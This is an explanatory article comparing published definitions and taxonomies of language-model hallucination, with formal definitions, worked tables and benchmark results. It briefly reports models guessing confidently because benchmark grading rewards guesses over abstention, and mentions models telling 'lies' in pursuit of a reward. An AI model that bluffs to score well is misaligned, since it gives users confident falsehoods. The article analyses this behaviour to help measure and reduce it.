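Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object that both surveys conflate whether a statement is true with whether the model had grounds for it. Several of them had worked on the 2022 survey, and they redefined its terms again. In their scheme, extrinsic hallucinations are inconsistent with the training data, and intrinsic ones are inconsistent with the input. They treat factuality, meaning agreement with the world, as separate from hallucination.

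They illustrate this with the Summer Olympics. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 says that the latest Games took place in Tokyo. By December 2024 that was false, because Paris had held the 2024 Games, but the model did not hallucinate, because its answer matched its training data. If it had answered Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, that would be an extrinsic hallucination. If the user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where the document says they were held, the true answer, "Paris", is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

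Outdated answers and invented ones need different fixes, which is a practical reason to separate them. A model that invents a bookstore should have responded that it had no information about such a shop. Correcting an outdated answer requires giving the model newer information, which abstaining would not supply.

The definition is difficult to apply, though. Bang and colleagues don't count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, which excludes popular myths. For example, many texts say that Edison invented the light bulb, when he actually improved on existing designs. Huang and colleagues treat a model's repetition of this myth as a hallucination.

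Few outsiders can search a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most models have trained on it. They also ask about animals and shops with made-up names. They avoid checking long answers against the web because a search could return facts newer than the training data. But a wrong answer about a stable fact on Wikipedia would also fail an ordinary test of factuality, so in practice conflict with training data and factual error are closer than their definitions suggest.

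Other researchers have not adopted the new definition consistently. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses it, but Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with training data "or reality", which recombines the two standards that Bang and colleagues had separated.

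### Crossing source and world

A claim can agree with its source and still be false, so one label cannot record both whether it agrees with the source and whether it is true. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) partly separates the two by using different labels for factual and non-factual hallucinations of names in a summary. The table below covers every combination of the two standards. It assumes that the hospital counted its patients correctly, that "six" means exactly six, and that the reader has not looked up whether drug D has a Canadian licence.

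| Relation to the source | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | A (70% of participants had fewer attacks) | "On Mars", copied from the document about the Olympics | A, if nobody could check the hospital's count |
| Contradicted | "In Paris", given the same document | B (six of the 20 had fewer attacks) | B, if nobody could check the hospital's count |
| Neither | D (migraine is more common in women) | Khan as a former mayor, in 2015 | C (the Canadian licence), E (most adults with migraine improve), F (the drug caused the improvement) |

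The published schemes group the cases in this table differently. The next table shows how four of them classify the outputs in a summary of the migraine study, and the answer "Tokyo" when the user supplied no document. The classifications assume that no training text mentions a Canadian licence for drug D.

| Output | Maynez and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
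|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Faithfulness and factuality | Intrinsic |
| C | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Faithfulness and factuality | Intrinsic and extrinsic |
| D | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Faithfulness | Intrinsic |
| E | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Faithfulness, and perhaps factuality as an overclaim | Intrinsic, and perhaps extrinsic |
| "Tokyo" | Does not apply | Intrinsic, if world knowledge counts as the source | Factuality | Not a hallucination |

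Some of these labels require a judgement. Huang and colleagues mostly illustrate faithfulness errors with contradictions, but their examples of context inconsistency also include a model making a nurse female when the text doesn't mention the nurse's gender. By that standard, D is unfaithful too. Bang and colleagues count anything the input doesn't support as "intrinsic", so D is extrinsic in the 2022 survey and intrinsic in *HalluLens*. C meets the *HalluLens* definitions of both intrinsic and extrinsic.

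Adding truth as a second standard still doesn't separate C, which is invented, from E and F, which are inferred. All three are in the same cell of the table that classifies outputs against both the source and the world, and all three would move to the next cell if they turned out to be false.

The 2020 definition comes closest to separating them. Maynez and colleagues would label E intrinsic because it is built from the study's own material, and C extrinsic because it is not. The 2022 redefinition removed that difference. But the 2020 definition is only a partial solution, because it also groups E with B, which misreports a number, and with the claim about Khan, which was invented using names from the article.

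### Definitions in symbols

Two attempts to make the categories exact use logical notation. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) starts from programs that turn data into sentences. "Source ⊨ output" means that the source entails the output, and "¬output" is the denial of the output. Van Deemter also asks whether the output entails the source, since an output that does has left nothing out.

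| Source ⊨ output? | Output ⊨ source? | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Well matched | "An affordable Italian restaurant" |
| Yes | No | Too weak | "An Italian restaurant" |
| No | Yes | Too strong | "An affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant" |
| No | No | Independent, if the source does not entail ¬output | "A vegetarian restaurant" |
| No | No | Contradictory, if source ⊨ ¬output | "An affordable Norwegian restaurant" |

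Ji and colleagues would call both vegetarian examples extrinsic, though only "a vegetarian restaurant" also omits information in the data. They have no label for "an Italian restaurant", which omits the price but adds nothing.

In the migraine example, A is too weak because it omits that there were only 20 patients. This may be acceptable in a summary, which van Deemter notes needs to entail only the most important parts of its source. B is contradictory. C, D, E and F are each independent when judged alone. But a summary that repeats the whole study and then adds the Canadian licence is too strong, so the label depends on whether one judges sentences or whole texts.

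Van Deemter acknowledges that the scheme doesn't consider whether the output is true or what it is about, so "The cat is on the mat" is independent of the restaurant data in the same way as "a vegetarian restaurant". The paper leaves open whether an addition counts as a hallucination if the source makes it highly probable but doesn't entail it. E and F raise the same difficulty in a weaker form, since the study makes them somewhat more probable.

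Bang and colleagues treat all the training data as the source when they define extrinsic hallucination. Van Deemter raises a logical problem with this kind of definition in a footnote. Training texts contradict one another, and in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so if a hallucination were anything the training data as a whole fail to entail, nothing would be a hallucination. Bang and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting support from any part of the data, but then two contradictory answers can both count as supported.

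Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, define hallucination for any question, with or without a source. Let q be the question, LLM(q) the model's response and F(q) the set of acceptable responses. The response is a hallucination if

LLM(q) ∉ F(q)

that is, if it is not one of the acceptable responses. Everything then depends on how one draws up the set. Li and colleagues concede that a correct answer in different words from those listed would count as a hallucination under the formula.

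They then define several types, including one for logical inconsistencies. With T for the set of true statements, I(q) for the instructions in the question and X for the training data, three of the others are:

- Factual: some statement s in the response is not in T.
- Faithfulness: for some instruction i in I(q), LLM(q) ⊭ i, meaning that the response does not satisfy i.
- Procedural: every statement s in the response is in T, but x ⊭ s for every such s and every item x in X.

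One answer can contain several types of error. Li and colleagues discuss an answer about Joe Biden's achievements as president that gives the wrong start date for his presidency, then drifts to Donald Trump's term and attributes Trump's tariffs on China to Biden. They label the answer as having factual, faithfulness and logical errors.

"Procedural hallucination" is meant to name a true statement without a basis, such as C if drug D turned out to have a Canadian licence. Li and colleagues describe it as covering correct statements reached through flawed reasoning or without evidence, but their formula does not match that description. The formula tests each training item separately, so it would classify a sound deduction that needs two documents as a procedural hallucination. It also requires every statement in the response to lack support, so a response with one well-supported sentence would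 not qualify, however many lucky guesses it contained. Finally, it includes nothing about how the model reached its answer, which is needed to identify flawed reasoning.

### Separating the inferred from the invented

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD* (short for hallucination detection), try to make finer distinctions with 11 categories. Seven concern faithfulness: the wrong type of task, a missed requirement, contradiction of the input, baseless information, omission, self-contradiction and incoherent structure. The other four concern factuality:

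- A factual recall error gets a single fact wrong, such as answering "Barcelona" when asked where the footballer Lionel Messi plays now.
- A factual inference error combines or interprets several facts wrongly, for example by confusing periods or reversing cause and effect.
- A fabricated entity is something that doesn't exist, such as the "Sapphire Lattice", an underwater crystal network that supposedly makes tropical seas turquoise.
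- A fictional attribution is an unverifiable claim about something real, such as an invented quotation.

To obtain examples, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o insert one error of a chosen type into a correct output. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 90,000 examples to recognise the types, and checked a separate test set by hand. The model found 55 of the 74 fabricated entities but only 9 of the 54 factual inference errors. It often labelled the ones it missed as free of hallucination, and it also confused inference errors with recall errors.

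The team measured performance with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged cases that were actual errors. When they gave the model relevant Wikipedia passages, the score rose from 27 to 52 for inference errors and from 81 to 98 for fabricated entities.

This model was therefore worse at detecting false connections between real things than at detecting nonexistent things. The evidence is limited because the sample is small and the errors were inserted deliberately. More importantly, the category doesn't quite match unsupported inference. Xu and colleagues define factual inference errors as contradicting established knowledge, so a Wikipedia passage can expose them. Nobody has established whether drug D works, so E and F contradict nothing. In a summary they would count as baseless information, as C would. The scheme separates inferred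 claims from invented ones only when someone already knows that the conclusion is false.

### True additions and copied errors

The value of a true addition depends on the task. Maynez and colleagues accept additions to a summary if they are correct and improve it, as when a sports report explains the state of the league. Ji and colleagues are more cautious, because readers can't verify such additions from the source. They also mention models that reveal a real person's email address from the training data. The address is still extrinsic, and it is harmful because it is accurate. Xu and colleagues count unsupported material as an error only when the user wants the output to stay strictly within the input. Under that rule, D is an error in a summary of the study but not in an article about migraine.

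The opposite case is a false source that the model copies faithfully, as with A if the hospital miscounted. A is then faithful under Ji and colleagues' definition and is not a hallucination under Bang and colleagues'. Read literally, Huang and colleagues' definition makes it a factuality hallucination, because it conflicts with the facts. A doctor who relies on the summary is misinformed, though it seems unfair to hold the model responsible for the hospital's mistake. Recording agreement with the source separately from truth, as in the table that crosses them, shows both that the model followed its source and that the output is false.

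### Requested fiction and misleading omission

A short story consists mostly of false statements without a source. Maynez and colleagues say that open-ended writing requires a model to hallucinate. Bang and colleagues mention fiction in a footnote as a case where invention is welcome, and Xu and colleagues exclude creative fiction from their categories of fabrication. Li and colleagues need no exception for fiction, because a good story is among the acceptable responses to a request for one. A story can still contradict its own earlier chapters, an error Zhang and colleagues would call context-conflicting.

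Omission is harder to classify. Xu and colleagues count it as an error when the task calls for complete information. Li and colleagues go further and class an incomplete answer as a faithfulness hallucination. For example, a model might be asked when Biden took office and whom he defeated, and correctly give only the date. Taken literally, their definition would also apply to "I don't know", which answers neither part of the question. It would then penalise abstention, which Bang and colleagues recommend as a way to prevent hallucination.

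An omission can also mislead without breaking any instruction. Van Deemter gives the example of a weather forecast that doesn't mention a coming hurricane, so listeners conclude there will be none. Another example, borrowed from work on the logic of lying, is a speaker who truthfully boasts of a permanent job at a company without adding that the company is nearly bankrupt.

Statement A misleads in the same way when a salesman says it, although it is both entailed and true, the best position in the table. The listener then makes the unsupported inference that the drug works for most people. Van Deemter suggests that annotators could try to label such half-truths in essays, but expects them to disagree often because they would have to judge what a reader is likely to infer.

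## Errors sorted by what the model knows

Two models can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. Suppose a user asks when regulators licensed a drug, and both models name the same wrong year. One may never have been trained on text that gives the right year, while the other may retain it but fail to produce it. Checking the answers against a document or the facts puts both errors in the same category. Several researchers therefore sort errors by whether the model had the information it needed. When they say a model "knows" something, they usually mean only that its parameters retain enough to produce the right answer.

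### Facts that follow no pattern

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai was born in the autumn.

The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, explain such answers in two steps, one for each stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word. Much of what it learns follows patterns, so it can spell correctly in sentences it has never encountered. Birthdays follow no pattern, so memorising a million of them would not help a person or a model guess the next person's. But pretraining does teach the model that a date usually comes after "was born on", so a model that predicts text well will write a date there even for a person whose birthday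 was missing from the training text, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

How often this happens depends on how many facts are missing, which Kalai and colleagues estimate with a method devised by Alan Turing. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. Suppose a training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be new to the model, and it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may have memorised many of the 2,000, but their number indicates how many other birthdays are missing. The training text mentions every country's capital many times, so by the same reasoning errors about capitals should be rare, and they are.

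A more general theorem lies behind this estimate. Imagine a sorting test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. A language model can take the test if we treat it as accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above a threshold (one divided by the number of possible errors). The theorem is:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

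Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For people whose birthdays are missing, a model can sort right dates from wrong ones no better than chance, so the first term is 2 × ½ = 1. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the second term is about 0.005. If δ is small, the model will therefore be wrong almost every time. The theorem assumes error-free training text, so real models, which also learn falsehoods, may do worse.

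The result applies only to calibrated models, as Kalai and Santosh Vempala indicated in the title of an earlier version, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and answers "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated, because its probabilities are nothing like those of ordinary text. Later training can make a language model abstain too, but makes it somewhat less calibrated.

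Rare facts also don't account for every invented answer. Publications usually appear many times, on home pages, in CVs and in journals, so by this argument models should seldom get them wrong, but models are known for inventing references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a revised version of Kalai and colleagues' paper published in *Nature*, suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. If so, a model can invent an answer even when its training text contained the fact many times.

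### Why models guess

A model that lacks a fact has no good answer to give, but it could still say "I don't know", and developers train models after pretraining partly to stop them from stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this training. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined grade this way, and the tenth gives at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

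On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, this rule ranks the OpenAI model o4-mini slightly above GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. The rule starts from a threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

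p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining only when p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 60% sure should abstain and one that is 80% sure should answer. (The 2025 paper misprints the cost at this threshold as 2.)

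For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether such a rule changes which system looks better. They gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers twice, keeps the first answer if it judges the two consistent, and otherwise abstains. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered all four scores, Gemini's from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question stated a rule equivalent to losing one point per error, the safeguard raised all four, Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55. Under rules equivalent to losing three or nine points per error, every model without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

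The experiment shows that ordinary grading penalises a safeguard that works. The explanation also requires that developers have rejected such safeguards for that reason, which the experiment doesn't show. The negative scores also suggest that better grading of existing models won't be enough by itself, because the models answered too often even when the question stated the penalty for an error. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that chatbot users rarely specify how certain they want an answer to be.

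### A familiar name

Whether a model abstains also depends on its internal workings. Claude, for example, has a default circuit, a set of connected features inside the network, that stops it from answering unless the subject is familiar. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example in which Claude answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, a name it does not recognise. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, Claude claimed that Batkin played chess.

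The same thing can happen without any intervention when a name is familiar to the model but the details are missing. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, this explains why models might make confident errors about well-known people yet refuse to answer questions about obscure ones.

Another test by Kalai and colleagues fits this description. They asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each model gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year. Kalai has published enough for the name to be familiar. However, the circuit finding comes from Claude and may not apply to the other models. If it does, the riskiest questions are about people and things that the training text mentions often enough for a model to recognise them but too rarely for it to retain the details.

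### Lacking the answer or failing to use it

In the cases of Kalai's birthday and the fictitious chess player, the model lacks the fact. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) argues that models also make many errors when they have the required knowledge. It labels these errors "HK+" and uses "HK−" for errors made when the model's parameters do not hold the right answer. HK+ errors were common across the models and question sets tested. Different models also erred on different questions, so the paper recommends training error detectors on examples from the model they will be used on.

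The difference matters for fixing the errors. A search program can supply a fact that the model lacks, but it is less clear why it would help when the model already has the fact.

Counting letters in a word is a clear case of failing to use available information, because the question contains the word. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. It failed because it processes text in chunks, such as "D" and "EEP", rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word one letter at a time and counted correctly.

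With most facts it is harder to tell which kind of error has occurred, since nobody can read a model's parameters to see what they hold. One solution, used in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), is to fix in advance whether a model could have the answer, and then judge whether its response suits that condition. Some of the questions concern gaps in the model's knowledge or facts that have gone out of date. Others ask for a value that is missing from a document the model has received.

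Statement C in the migraine example, about drug D's Canadian licence, would be an error of this last kind if the user had asked what the study says about licensing, because the correct answer would be that the study doesn't mention it. This approach avoids guessing about the model's parameters, but it works only where the researcher can control or reliably predict what information the model has available. Ordinary factual questions need a different test.

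### Asking again in other words

Kim and colleagues, whose audit found that few papers separate hallucination from uncertainty, infer what a model knows from its behaviour, using what they call the re-elicitation test. When a model gets a question wrong, they ask it again with different wording, instructions and settings for how randomly it picks each word, but they never add a hint. If any attempt produces the right answer, they conclude that the model can access the knowledge.

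Some researchers borrow the term "semantic illusion" from psychology for errors that a model corrects on another attempt. People readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's.

For the formal definitions, let Q be the question, r(c) the model's response under condition c, and c₀ the original condition. V(Q) is the set of other conditions, each a combination of wording, instruction and setting. If r(c₀) is correct, there is no error to classify. Otherwise the question receives one of three labels, where c ranges over c₀ and everything in V(Q):

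- **Semantic illusion:** r(c) is correct for at least one c.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** r(c) is correct for no c, and for at least one c it expresses uncertainty.
- **Confabulation:** for every c, r(c) is wrong and expresses no uncertainty.

Kim and colleagues count semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, but not expressed uncertainty. They call an answer "confident" if it does not explicitly express doubt.

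They tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA, with no documents to consult. Each question came in 30 paraphrases, with three instructions that asked for a short answer and five randomness settings. In a second round, they added a fourth instruction, which invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table gives the share of wrongly answered questions under each label, using ten paraphrases.

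| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the invitation | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| With the invitation | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The invitation removed about 90% of the confabulations and hardly affected the semantic illusions. This fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that models guess because they act as if they were taking an exam in which a blank answer scores zero. The shares come from questions that the team built for the study, so they don't measure how common each kind of error is in ordinary use.

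The team then applied 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Each method received only the original question, without the paraphrases or the labels. Seven rely on signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement between repeated answers. Among the errors they flagged, these seven corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions and 3.9% of the confabulations. When the labelling included the invitation, the figures were 30.4% and 2.2%. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, but they too corrected more of the semantic illusions. Outside knowledge evidently helps only if it includes the fact that the model lacks.

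When models were not invited to say "I don't know", the seven detection methods missed about a third of the errors of either kind. When models were invited to say it, the methods missed half of the confabulations that remained. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between methods.

The team also compared scores from the methods that rate how likely an answer is to be a hallucination. Answers that expressed uncertainty had the highest average score, at 0.61, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. A detector can therefore appear successful by flagging answers in which the model has already admitted doubt, which are the ones where readers least need a warning.

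### What one right answer proves

The labels depend on which paraphrases the researchers try. Suppose a model answers a question correctly under 5% of possible wordings. The chance that ten randomly chosen wordings produce no right answer is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 30 wordings, it falls to about 21%. The same error can therefore be a confabulation in a small study and a semantic illusion in a larger one. Adding paraphrases can't turn a semantic illusion into a confabulation, because the model has already given a right answer. For this reason, Kim and colleagues treat their share of confabulations as an upper limit on the knowledge that a model can't access.

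Labels based on ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on all 30, at about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The labels are therefore reasonably repeatable, but they could still misdescribe what the model knows.

A model that guesses often enough will sometimes be right. Suppose it has no information about the month in which someone was born and picks one of the 12 at random each time. It has a 58% chance of naming the right month at least once in ten attempts, and a 93% chance in 30. If it does, the test would classify its ignorance as a semantic illusion. For a full date the chances are only about 3% and 8%, so the problem is worst where there are few plausible answers. Real attempts are less independent, since a model may repeat the same guess.

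The team's data don't rule out luck. For the typical semantic illusion, only 17% of the paraphrases produced the right answer with Gemma and 13% with Llama, about the rate expected from guessing blindly among six to eight candidates. Kim and colleagues verified that the paraphrases do not, on average, make the right answer more probable. This is good evidence that the wordings contain no hints, but a model can guess correctly without one. Reporting how often each question gets a right answer, and comparing that with the rate expected from guessing, would be more informative than asking whether a right answer ever occurs.

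A related objection applies to the difference in correction rates. If confabulations are by definition the errors that survive every rephrasing, we should expect them to be hard to correct. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears with correction methods that don't use rephrasing, which shows that the labels predict more than the results of the rephrasing test. But a question that a model never gets right may be harder than one it gets right a sixth of the time, and a gradual scale of difficulty would produce the same gap as two distinct kinds of error.

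The labels are also odd because they apply to questions, while a user sees a single answer. If a model confidently gives a wrong date in reply to the original question, never gets it right, and says "I don't know" under just one other condition, the label is expressed uncertainty. Yet the user received a confident falsehood, which is how Kim and colleagues define a hallucination. If a model declines to answer the original question but answers a paraphrase correctly, the formal definition classes this as a semantic illusion, and so a hallucination, although the user received no false statement. Because one admission of doubt is enough for the label of expressed uncertainty, some of the drop in confabulations from 0.36 to 0.04 may reflect the labelling rule.

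A persistent error also does not reliably show that a model lacks knowledge. A model that has learned from its training text the myth that Edison invented the light bulb may repeat it however the question is worded. This would be labeled confabulation, the same label given to a wrong answer about a birthday the model never learned.

The test requires questions with agreed answers. In the migraine example, nobody has established whether drug D works, so statement F, that the drug caused the improvement, cannot be marked right or wrong. A researcher could instead ask whether the study *shows* that the drug caused it, and the right answer is no. If a model gives this answer under some wordings but asserts F under others, it can access the principle that such a claim needs a comparison group but fails to apply it. F would then come from a semantic illusion, whereas C could be a confabulation.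 Kim and colleagues tested only factual questions, so we don't yet know whether unsupported inferences behave this way.

### Random errors and persistent errors

An earlier paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), gives "confabulation" almost the opposite meaning, using it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary in this sense if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that determines which words the program draws. For example, given identical instructions, a model may sometimes say correctly that the cancer drug sotorasib targets a protein variant called KRAS G12C, and at other times wrongly name G12D.

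The definition leaves out systematic failures of reasoning, "lies" that a model tells in pursuit of a reward, and errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained a misconception. Farquhar and colleagues believe that these have different causes and that grouping them all under "hallucination" is unhelpful. On their account, a model that regularly mistakes improvement after treatment for improvement because of treatment would not be confabulating when it wrote F.

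To detect arbitrary answers, they measure how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question repeatedly. The method has three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the question, ten in most of their experiments.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France.
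3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

The formula is

semantic entropy = −Σ P(m) ln P(m)

where P(m) is the probability of meaning m and the sum covers all the meanings. In the simplest version, P(m) is the share of the sampled answers with that meaning. Suppose that a user asks which country first licensed a drug, and that four of ten answers name Canada, three Japan, two Brazil and one Norway. The semantic entropy is

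−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28

The unit is the nat, which is used with natural logarithms. Ten answers that all differ in meaning give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, and ten identical answers give 0, whether they are right or wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions, on topics from trivia to biology and school mathematics. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one about 79% of the time, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Chance would be 50%. The figure was 69% for ordinary entropy, which treats every difference in wording as a difference in the answer, and 70% for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

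These results count every wrong answer, including consistent errors that the method isn't designed to catch, so the method may do better on arbitrary errors alone. It can also flag correct answers. When asked about the launch of a television service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program treated these as different meanings because the year doesn't entail the day, so it flagged the answer as a likely confabulation even though the year was right.

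The 2024 sense of confabulation is still in use. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, describes it as answering without sufficient knowledge, so that repeated answers are arbitrary or inconsistent with one another. Half a year later, Kim and colleagues published their definition, which requires the errors to persist. Yarin Gal of Oxford worked on both the 2024 paper and Kim and colleagues' paper.

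The next table applies the two definitions to ten answers to one question. In this example, the first answer is wrong, and the ten include both repeated draws and answers to different wordings of the question.

| The ten answers | Semantic entropy | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten identical wrong answers | 0 | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Ten different wrong answers | 2.30 | Confabulation | Confabulation |
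| Four right; three, two and one for different wrong answers | 1.28 | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Nine identical wrong answers and one "I don't know" | 0.33 | Probably not a confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |

Both definitions count it as confabulation when a model has no information and makes a new wrong guess each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. They disagree about the sotorasib example, which Farquhar and colleagues chose to illustrate confabulation. Kim and colleagues would call the model's wrong answers in that example semantic illusions, because it sometimes gets the target right. A misconception that a model repeats every time is clearly a confabulation under Kim and colleagues' definition, but Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 definition excludes it.

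Both teams attribute confabulation to missing knowledge, though Kim and colleagues also include cases where the model has the knowledge but can't access it. One team looks for confabulation in answers that vary, and the other in answers that are never right, so a claim that a method detects "confabulations" is ambiguous. Repeating the question exposes arbitrary errors, but a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a semantic entropy of 0, the same as a model that is right every time.

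## How invented answers are counted

Published hallucination rates differ in what researchers count as an error and in what they divide the errors by. The choice of denominator can change which of two models has the lower rate. Suppose two models are each asked 100 factual questions and may reply "I don't know". Model X gets 70 right and 18 wrong, and abstains on 12. Model Y gets 40 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 40.

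| Wrong answers divided by | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 18% | 20% |
| Questions attempted (88 and 60) | 20% | 33% |
| Questions not answered correctly (30 and 60) | 60% | 33% |

Dividing the number of false answers by all questions gives the chance that a question like these will get a false answer. Dividing by attempts gives the chance that an answer is false. Model X does better on both measures. Dividing by the questions not answered correctly gives how often a model answers falsely instead of abstaining when it fails to find the right answer. Model X does much worse on this measure because it guesses more often than it abstains.

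The last rate can't tell a user how often to expect a false answer unless the user also has the model's accuracy, the share of all questions it gets right:

wrong answers ÷ all questions = (1 − accuracy) × (wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly)

For Model X this is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. The last rate can also rise when a model improves. If Model Y learned the answers to ten of the questions it used to decline, it would have 50 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 30 abstentions. Its rate would rise from 33% to 40% even though it made no new errors.

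### Short questions with one answer

The simplest way to count invented answers is to ask for facts that have one short, agreed answer. SimpleQA, the set of questions that Kalai and colleagues used to test penalties for guessing, works like this:

1. People write questions that each have a single correct answer, such as a name or a date.
2. The model answers without a search engine or documents.
3. Another model, the grader, compares each answer with the reference answer and marks it as right, wrong or not attempted.
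4. The researchers count the marks and divide.

AA-Omniscience is a harder successor from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program drew 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, health and software, and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

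The grader has a fourth mark, for answers that are accurate but not precise enough. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is right, "25" is partially right and "28.0" is wrong. With c right answers, p partially right, i wrong and a abstentions, the firm's hallucination rate is

i ÷ (p + i + a)

so it divides by the questions not answered correctly. The firm also publishes a net score, 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a), which subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

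The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the new figures can't be compared with older ones. The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and its results page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy is given as a range because the firm ranks it second, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

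| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | about 65–79% | about 12–21% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | about 2% | 4% |

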